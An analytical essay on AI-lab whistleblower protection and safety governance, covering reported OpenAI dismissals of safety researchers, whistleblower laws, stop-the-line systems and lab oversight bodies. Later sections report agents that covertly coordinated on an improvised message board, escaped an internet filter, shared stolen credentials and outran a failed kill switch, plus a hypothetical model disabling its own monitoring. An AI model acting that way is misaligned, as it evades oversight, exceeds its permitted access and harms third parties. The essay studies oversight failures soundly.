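*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee said the company had retaliated by dismissing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties.

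The figure rests on a few dozen people at most and on their own accounts of why they suffered. It also leaves out everyone whose company listened and fixed the problem, because such cases rarely become public scandals. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing to a manager and 200 of them suffer for it. If one in ten of those 200 goes public, but only one in 200 of the other 800, the public learns of 20 people who suffered and 4 who didn't, so 83% of the known whistleblowers suffered, although the rate among all who reported is 20%.

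Large surveys avoid this problem by asking ordinary employees. A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 Australian public servants for a study published in 2008. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 22% said managers or colleagues had treated them badly because of it. In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of the federal employees who believed others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats.

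The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association of compliance officers, has published much less stable figures. Among US employees who reported misconduct, the share who said they had suffered retaliation was 22% in its 2013 survey, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Workplaces can hardly have changed that fast, so much of the rise probably comes from changes in how the association chose and questioned respondents.

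Surveys usually miss people who have already lost their jobs, and they count some who would have received the same bad review even if they had said nothing. English speak-up guardians recorded harm in only about 4% of cases, but they usually hear from people early, before a manager has had much chance to retaliate. Based on the two government surveys, the chance of mistreatment seems to be between a fifth and a third, though nobody has measured the rate in AI labs. Most of the mistreatment in those surveys isn't dismissal.

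### David Lochridge and the Titan

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. In January 2018 David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report listing safety problems. He was especially worried that the company hadn't scanned the carbon-fibre hull for hidden flaws. OceanGate dismissed him within days.

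Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many retaliation claims. OceanGate sued him, alleging among other things that he had misused its confidential information. The two sides settled before the end of the year, and he dropped his complaint. In June 2023 Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive.

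The US Coast Guard reported in August 2025 that OceanGate had used dismissals, and the threat of them, to discourage staff and contractors from raising safety concerns. The investigators also criticised OSHA for being slow to deal with Lochridge's complaint, and concluded that government officials had missed a chance to intervene five years before the accident.

Lochridge was right about the design and about OceanGate's refusal to test it properly, though he didn't predict the exact failure. The hull he worried about cracked in 2019, and OceanGate replaced it with another of the same material, which later imploded.

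Lochridge had formal legal protection, but he still had to defend a lawsuit while he waited for the agency. OceanGate's accusation also made the dispute partly about his conduct. Such an accusation can be true, but a company with something to hide can make it as easily as an honest one.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator examining the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and also worked on that investigation. Before joining OpenAI, all three had worked on a paper arguing that labs should keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of bad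 intentions.

They were also openly critical. In September, when many lab employees were posting their fears about AI, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Wang wrote about the danger of rushing towards self-improving AI. Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

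The inquiry that ended in their dismissal seems to have begun with a leak. On 1 September The Information reported on a technique behind Astra that reportedly improved the model while making its reasoning less visible. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team then called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside OpenAI, partly in messages set to disappear.

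OpenAI announced that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not say what the information was.

A week later the three published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, in which Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of The Information's article. They said that the leak had damaged their own efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to models that people can't monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them. Each of them gave a different account of what had happened:

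- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three added that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove the access when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
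- Balesni said that OpenAI had dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, and he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI replied on 9 October with an internal memo and a public statement. It said that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports the company's claim that its inquiry had found a breach of trust going beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI also praised their willingness to challenge ideas and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which the three had feared it would abandon.

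On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked for answers to eleven sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or spoken to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan had written to Altman on the same subject in 2024, after a group of insiders publicly accused the company of recklessness.

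### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The central disagreement is whether OpenAI had clear rules. In a post quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company wrote that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers say the policies were changing while they worked and that they followed the norms of the time. OpenAI has not published the text of each policy or the date it took effect, which would do much to settle the disagreement.

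It also hasn't identified the information, or said whether the three revealed anything secret or only used a forbidden channel. The difference matters because sending a model design to an outsider may do serious damage, while discussing published research on Signal probably does none. The disappearing messages make it harder to find out which happened. Many security-conscious people use them routinely, but an employee who uses them to discuss work with outsiders also deletes evidence that could clear their name.

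OpenAI's explanations are not fully consistent either. On 1 October, according to The Straits Times, the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later, OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to the communication with METR, although Korbak says that was the reason OpenAI gave him.

Some facts favour the company. In their letter, the three mention a petition for slower AI development that 394 OpenAI employees had signed, so OpenAI could have punished many other critics if criticism alone had been the offence. It also had reason to worry about security, since the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. And an employer may keep quiet about the details because it owes former staff some privacy or expects a lawsuit.

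But dismissing a few prominent signatories can frighten the rest as much as a mass dismissal would. The three also had jobs in which criticism was hard to separate from handling information. Korbak, for instance, couldn't help METR investigate OpenAI without giving it information. On the public evidence, a real breach and a pretext are both plausible, and so is a minor breach that OpenAI punished more severely because of who committed it.

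### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute two years earlier. Woo and Palazzolo reported in April 2024, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner later said he had received a formal warning after taking a memo about weak security to the board. OpenAI accused him of leaking a document he considered harmless, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments.

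His most serious claim, reported in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, is that OpenAI told him he would have received only another warning if not for the security memo. If that is accurate, he may have lost his job for criticising the company, even if he also broke a rule. That July, OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised didn't lead to his departure.

Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who worked on product policy, opposed OpenAI's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence, alleging that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She denies it, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The public has seen no evidence either way. The accusation does not concern secrets or safety, so an investigator could in principle judge it without considering her criticism.

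### Telling punishment from discipline

Employees who see a critic lose their job have to guess the reason, and a reasonable guess can discourage them even when the company has acted fairly. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab punishes critics. A lab of that kind would dismiss a prominent critic in any given year with a probability of 20%. A fair lab would do so with a probability of 4%, and only for a real breach. When a critic is dismissed, the employee should raise the 30% to

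(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04) ≈ 0.68

The employee now thinks that the lab probably punishes critics, which may be wrong. A statement that the dismissal "was not about raising concerns" hardly helps, because a fair lab and a punitive one would both issue it. The lab has to produce evidence that a punitive lab would struggle to produce. In this example, evidence five times as likely to come from a fair lab as from a punitive one would bring the employee's estimate of the probability that it punishes critics back to 30%.

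Giving critics immunity from dismissal would not solve this, because anyone who expected to lose their job, or a spy, could then gain protection by filing a safety complaint.

Written reasons for a dismissal would help if the company gave them before its final decision and named the rule broken, the date and the act. The employee could then answer a specific accusation, and the company couldn't easily change its explanation later. Courts already treat shifting explanations as a sign that an employer is hiding its motive. The employee, not the company, could decide whether to release the document, so the company's duty to protect the employee's privacy would no longer be a reason for silence.

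Someone the critic hasn't criticised should decide whether to dismiss them. Korbak says he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. Whoever made the decision, his colleagues would have found a decision by an outside lawyer reporting to independent directors more convincing than one by an executive responsible for the work he was criticising. Using an outside lawyer is only a partial safeguard, though, because the directors choose and pay the lawyer.

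The most informative evidence would be how the company treated other people who did the same thing. Imagine that 40 employees discussed work with outsiders in disappearing messages, that 10 of the 40 were public critics, and that the company dismissed three people, all of them critics. If it had chosen without regard to criticism, the chance of that would be

(10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.012

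or about 1%. Such a result would need a good explanation. One could exist, since the three might have shared more sensitive material than everyone else.

The comparison fails if the company looked for breaches only among its critics, because an investigator can find breaches only on the phones they check. In OpenAI's case, the leaked article was about monitoring models, so even an honest investigator would have started with the people who worked on monitoring, who were also among the company's most vocal critics. An independent reviewer would therefore need to know whose phones the company asked to see and why, as well as what it found on them.

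### A danger that breaks no rule

Suppose a researcher on a lab's safety team in San Francisco discovers that a new model twice found a way to switch off its own monitoring during a test designed to provoke bad behaviour. The lab follows its safety framework, reviews the result and decides to let staff use the model anyway. She tells her manager that she thinks the decision is dangerous. A month later the lab dismisses her for sharing confidential logs.

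California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. It wouldn't help an employee who warns of a danger but has no reason to think anyone has broken the law. SB 53, which California passed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, also protects some warnings about danger.

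The law applies to her employer if it is a *frontier developer*, a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The leading labs qualify. She must also be a *covered employee*, meaning her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the lab's servers and notices the same thing probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. This is a serious gap because anyone in the company may be the first to see a problem.

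Next, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

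A model that switches off its monitoring fits the last of these. Linking that behaviour to 50 deaths is harder. She doesn't have to prove that a disaster will happen, but a lawyer for the lab would argue that two odd test runs are neither specific nor substantial. Her position would be better if she had written down how the same behaviour could lead to mass harm once the model had access to real systems. A researcher worried about a chatbot that encourages delusions, or about job losses, would fail at this step however good the evidence.

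Protection also depends on whom the employee told. SB 53 protects disclosures to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, such as her manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A lab employee who takes a concern to a journalist, an outside researcher or an evaluator such as METR can't rely on this part of SB 53. The October 2026 dispute is largely about conversations with outsiders like these.

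A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must offer an insider an anonymous channel for reporting a danger, which she can use if she believes in good faith that the danger exists. The company must update her every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. It doesn't have to give reasons for rejecting her concern or hold the model back while it investigates.

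After her dismissal she can sue. She first has to show that her warning was more likely than not a contributing factor, though it needn't have been the only or main one. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the lab can show that it has dismissed other people for sharing material similar to the confidential logs, she will probably lose. If others received only a warning, she has a good chance of winning.

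Her confidentiality agreement can't stop her from reporting this kind of concern to the Attorney General. Federal trade-secret law is less helpful. It gives immunity to people who confidentially reveal a secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, and she doesn't suspect one. She can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and if she wins, the court can make the lab pay her legal fees. But a full case may take years, and by then the lab will have replaced the model several times.

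### Europe, Congress and the stock market

Other laws would treat her differently. The table compares SB 53 with the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, a bill in the US Congress on AI whistleblowers, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
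| Who has protection | Employees whose job covers critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53's AI rules | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Suspected fraud, or a breach of securities rules | AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger |
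| Recipient | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The company or a public authority; in some cases the public | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors |
| What the employer must prove | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway | That it had duly justified grounds | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a lab that dismisses a real danger may be breaking the law even if it has followed its own safety framework. The directive covers only breaches, but it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach.

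In the EU, insiders can report directly to the European Commission's AI Office, which has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. They can go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. If they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation. Insiders would need a job in an EU country to be confident of these rights, and most of the leading labs' researchers work in California or London.

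The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a British law that covers staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, suits her case better than any law in the table. It protects workers who tell their employer about a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule, and it cancels contract terms that would stop them. The worker needs a reasonable belief, and the Act sets no threshold of 50 deaths, but a tribunal might still find a danger from a future model too speculative.

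Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would fill the largest gaps in SB 53 by covering contractors and all employees, and it would stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

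Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so its employees can now use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US securities law, as staff at Google and Meta already could. The act protects reports about fraud and misleading statements to investors, not reports about danger, so the researcher would need to connect her warning to what investors were told. If Anthropic had told them that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, and she had good reason to think that its executives knew otherwise, her warning could count as a report of securities fraud. If Anthropic had frankly described the risk in its filings, she would have no such claim.

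An insider's legal protection can depend on whom she tells first. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects her even if she warns only her manager, but she has just 180 days after her dismissal to complain to the Labor Department. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay, a longer deadline, and a share of 10% to 30% of any penalties above $1 million that her information leads to. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission before the employer retaliated, so an employee who is dismissed after raising the problem only inside the company isn't covered.

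## Who can delay or stop a model

An insider who warns only her manager may have legal protection, but her manager may have no power over the model. Even if he agrees with her, he may be unable to pause a training run.

A listener may hold one of three powers. The power to halt lets them stop work at once, before anybody has established who is right. The power to withhold approval lets them keep a model from its next stage until they are satisfied. The power to advise lets them only make recommendations to the person who decides. A committee that approves releases can't help much when an engineer sees a model probing the company's network on a Friday night. The engineer on call who can switch off a job shouldn't decide whether the company ever releases the model.

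### Stopping the line

Toyota's assembly lines have a cord that any worker can pull when they see a defect. A team leader must then come and look. The line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, so most pulls don't stop production.

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, copied the idea in 2002 after its executives visited Japan. Under its Patient Safety Alert system, any employee who sees something likely to harm a patient must report it immediately and stop whatever could cause further harm. If the danger comes from a colleague's conduct, the hospital can take that colleague off work until it has resolved the problem. A hotline takes reports around the clock. In the most serious cases, the responsible executive must stop other work and respond immediately, and a committee of the hospital's board reviews the case before anyone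 can close it.

Cathie Furman and Robert Caplan, who worked on quality at the hospital, described the results in 2007. Staff had raised 6,112 alerts by the end of 2006, and the monthly average had grown from 3 to 285. Nurses raised 44% of the alerts, support staff who don't treat patients 23%, managers 20% and doctors 8%. The hospital processed most of them within 24 hours. At 285 a month, its roughly 5,000 staff were raising about 68 alerts a year per 100 employees, compared with 1.6 reports for the typical NAVEX hotline. The comparison is loose because many alerts concern small hazards, but it suggests that people report far more when reporting is part of the job and someone comes in response.

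It is harder to show that patients became safer. In 2004, two years after the system began, a patient, Mary McClinton, died because staff mistook a colourless antiseptic for the dye used in scans and injected her with it. The hospital then made safety its main goal, and it says its liability insurance costs fell by about three-quarters over the next decade. Nobody compared the hospital with similar ones that had no such system. In 2016, inspectors found enough problems to put its accreditation in doubt for a time.

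Any employee at an AI lab should be able to stop a training run for an hour, because a short stop is cheap, but someone with more authority and more evidence should decide whether to stop it for two weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that halting a run costs $2 million a day, that one staff alarm in 100 is real, and that catching a real problem early saves $50 million. An alarm is then worth $500,000 on average, while an hour's stop costs about $83,000. A two-week stop would cost $28 million, so it would make sense only if the chance of a real problem were above 56%.

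### An approver with a separate budget

For longer decisions, the best-known proposal comes from the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Engineers had asked for photographs of the shuttle's damaged wing but never got them. The board found that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and the waivers to them, as well as its costs and schedule. The safety staff who were supposed to check the programme depended on it for money.

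The Board recommended an independent technical authority. It would set the technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that rule, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the shuttle's boosters, couldn't have waived their launch restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger.

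NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to experts known as technical warrant holders. In 2006 it moved the engineering authority to a line running through the engineering directors of its centres, with separate authorities for safety and crew health. Projects don't pay for these officials' oversight. The head of the agency can still overrule them, as Michael Griffin did over Discovery in 2006, but the arrangement meant he had to do so openly and give his reasons.

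The Board took the US Navy as one of its models. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up a certification programme called SUBSAFE. Under its rules, a project manager can't waive a technical requirement and must choose among options that a separate technical authority finds acceptable. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since SUBSAFE began, it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which the programme had not certified. Better submarines must explain some of the improvement, but a record that long is unlikely to be luck.

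An approver who works for the company can come under pressure from it, as Boeing shows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert panel to examine the arrangement. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of these engineers, which reduced opportunities to interfere with them, but that retaliation remained possible, particularly through their salaries and their ranking for furloughs. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a congressional committee had published before the panel's report, 39% of the engineers who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

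A federal regulator had given these engineers the formal power to withhold approval. No safety researcher at an AI lab has that much formal power. But it was weaker than it looked, because the engineers' pay depended on the company whose work they were approving.

### What separate reviewers lose

A serious argument against giving people outside a project the power to delay or stop a model is that they hear about problems late, understand them less well and get a reputation for saying no. Engineers then stop telling them things. NASA had a safety organisation in 1986, but according to the Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference the night before the launch.

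Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo (2015) studied this problem inside two large British banks. Risk managers gained influence when they built tools that executives used and stayed involved in interpreting the results. Those who didn't became compliance specialists whom the business consulted only on narrow questions. The study covers only two banks, and influential risk managers aren't necessarily right, but the finding fits what the Presidential Commission described.

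Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) provide evidence for strong, separate risk functions. They scored large American bank holding companies on their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. This may be because careful banks chose to hire powerful risk officers. The scores also reflect standing and pay as well as independence, so the study does not show that an independent risk department helps if it is ignored.

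A lab might want to combine embedded safety researchers with separate reviewers, but this works only if the embedded researchers can speak frankly. In an invented example, embedded researchers notice 80% of serious problems but hold out against pressure to launch only 40% of the time, so they stop 32% of the problems. Separate reviewers notice 50% and hold out 80% of the time, so they stop 40%. If the embedded researchers report every problem they notice and the separate reviewers decide whether to launch, the lab stops 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If the researchers report only 60% of what they notice, because the manager who wants to launch also writes their performance reviews, the lab stops about 38%, which is worse than using separate reviewers alone.

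### How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

OpenAI has steadily integrated safety into research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists the teams it dissolved along the way. The Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, began in 2023 with a promise of 20% of the company's computing power and ended in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team that October and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months.

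Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in mid-2026 as the company merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, a vice-president for both. In August OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed its models for catastrophic risks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that other groups are continuing the work, with separate teams handling cybersecurity and biological risks.

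OpenAI has a reasonable argument for these changes. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, its president, said breaking up the Preparedness team would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." A safety team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can find problems but can do little about how the company trained it.

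The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for Brockman's view. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know that the board existed or understand what the messages between agents meant. Their colleagues rebuilt the affected server, which accidentally wiped the board, and the company restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and two days later one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. Closer integration might have helped the warning signs reach the people who had the power to stop the tests.

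One problem is whether a safety researcher can hold up a launch that her own vice-president wants. The failure of OpenAI's Superalignment team isn't good evidence against separate safety bodies, because the team wasn't really independent. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. A team with a separate name but no control over its resources is close to what the Columbia board criticised at NASA.

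After the changes, OpenAI's documents also no longer matched its organisation. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, lists the "Head of Preparedness" among the people who can propose changes to it, but the Preparedness team no longer existed three months later.

### Who holds the powers at the three labs

The table shows who can advise, approve or overrule at each lab, based mainly on the lab's own published documents. For Anthropic, the officer's powers come from the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Trust's come from Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the Trust.

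| | Who appoints it | Can staff reach it directly? | Can it overrule the chief executive? | Has it publicly done so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | They can ask for a summary of its advice | No | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | No route in the safety frameworks | Yes, it can delay a release | No known case |
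| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, from its own staff | Yes, with reports of breaches | Unclear; the two decide together | No known case |
| Anthropic's board | Shareholders and the Trust | No general route in the public policy | Yes | No known case |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | No published route | Only indirectly, by changing directors | No known case |
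| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Not published | No published route | Not published | No known case |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has an advisory group review the evidence on each covered model and recommend whether to deploy it. The company's leadership makes every final decision, may accept any remaining risk, and can act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The framework also instructs the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Members serve for one year and leadership decides whether to reappoint them, so those who recommend delay too often risk not being reappointed.

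The Safety and Security Committee has more power. Peters (2024) reported in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases* that the committee could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a stronger commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The full board can also reverse a decision by the chief executive. But the committee depends largely on management for its information, and its members have other jobs. OpenAI doesn't routinely publish what the committee recommends, so Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) had to write to Sam Altman on 9 September 2026 to ask whether the company had ever rejected a recommendation and when the committee had learned of the Hugging Face break-in.

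Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' frameworks in late 2025 and found that only Anthropic's describes a senior risk officer in detail. Under the May 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The policy didn't specify what would happen if they disagreed. Both people who have held the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders. A co-founder is hard to intimidate and knows the models well, but he owns a lot of stock and has worked with the chief executive for years.

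The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily decisions. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors, and have the right to elect a majority of the board. They can't hold back a model themselves, so they would have to persuade or replace the directors. That is too slow to stop a launch next week, but it could matter if a chief executive kept ignoring warnings. Anthropic also designed the Trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

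Google DeepMind has disclosed the least. Its 2025 safety framework says that when a model reaches a warning threshold, bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council will review and approve the response plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the first council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chairs the second. The councils therefore have access to the company's leadership but are not independent of it. According to The Wall Street Journal, DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure for years, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

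Even a clear legal power can fail when it is used. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Staff had a financial reason to want him back, since a large share sale was pending, but the board had also given them hardly any detail with which to judge its decision. A committee that halts a release without explaining why could meet the same resistance.

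### What stopped training in August and September 2026

OpenAI has since halted its own work more than once. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws well enough to reach the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework.

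The pause delayed Astra's release only briefly. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it was. The company released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, though it acknowledged, as Blumenthal pointed out, that Astra was "less monitorable". The release was consistent with the framework, which requires sufficient safeguards at that level but does not ban release. But OpenAI's leadership judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the same people decided to pause and to resume.

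The September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter that should have kept it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed this couldn't happen and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, so public pressure may have played some part.

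Writing the assumption down made the decision to stop much easier. Nobody had to argue about how dangerous the agent was, because the run no longer met the company's conditions for allowing it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring such documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, which would extend the power of approval from release to training.

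TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed during the September escape. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a replacement that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The replacement also cuts off output if the control system itself goes down.

Anthropic did not pause after OpenAI did in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its guardrails already prevent behaviour that might require a pause. That could be true, and a lab shouldn't have to stop because a competitor's controls failed. But OpenAI had also stated in its safety case that its controls were adequate, before an agent got through them. Outsiders can't know whether Anthropic is in a better position without seeing the results of attempts to break its guardrails.

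Nothing public shows that criticism from staff caused either of OpenAI's pauses. The company attributes them to a break-in, a capability test and a failed filter. Two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months before the break-in, and the company reportedly added no security measures. The team that saw the message board in late May didn't get the tests stopped either. OpenAI now says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". Staff may still have influenced how executives reacted once the damage was public, since some had warned of the problem and many of their colleagues wanted slower development.

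A less famous halt came closer to responding to what insiders had seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, describes giving a limited group access to a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built better tests. It could do this quietly, before any launch date or outside victim was involved.

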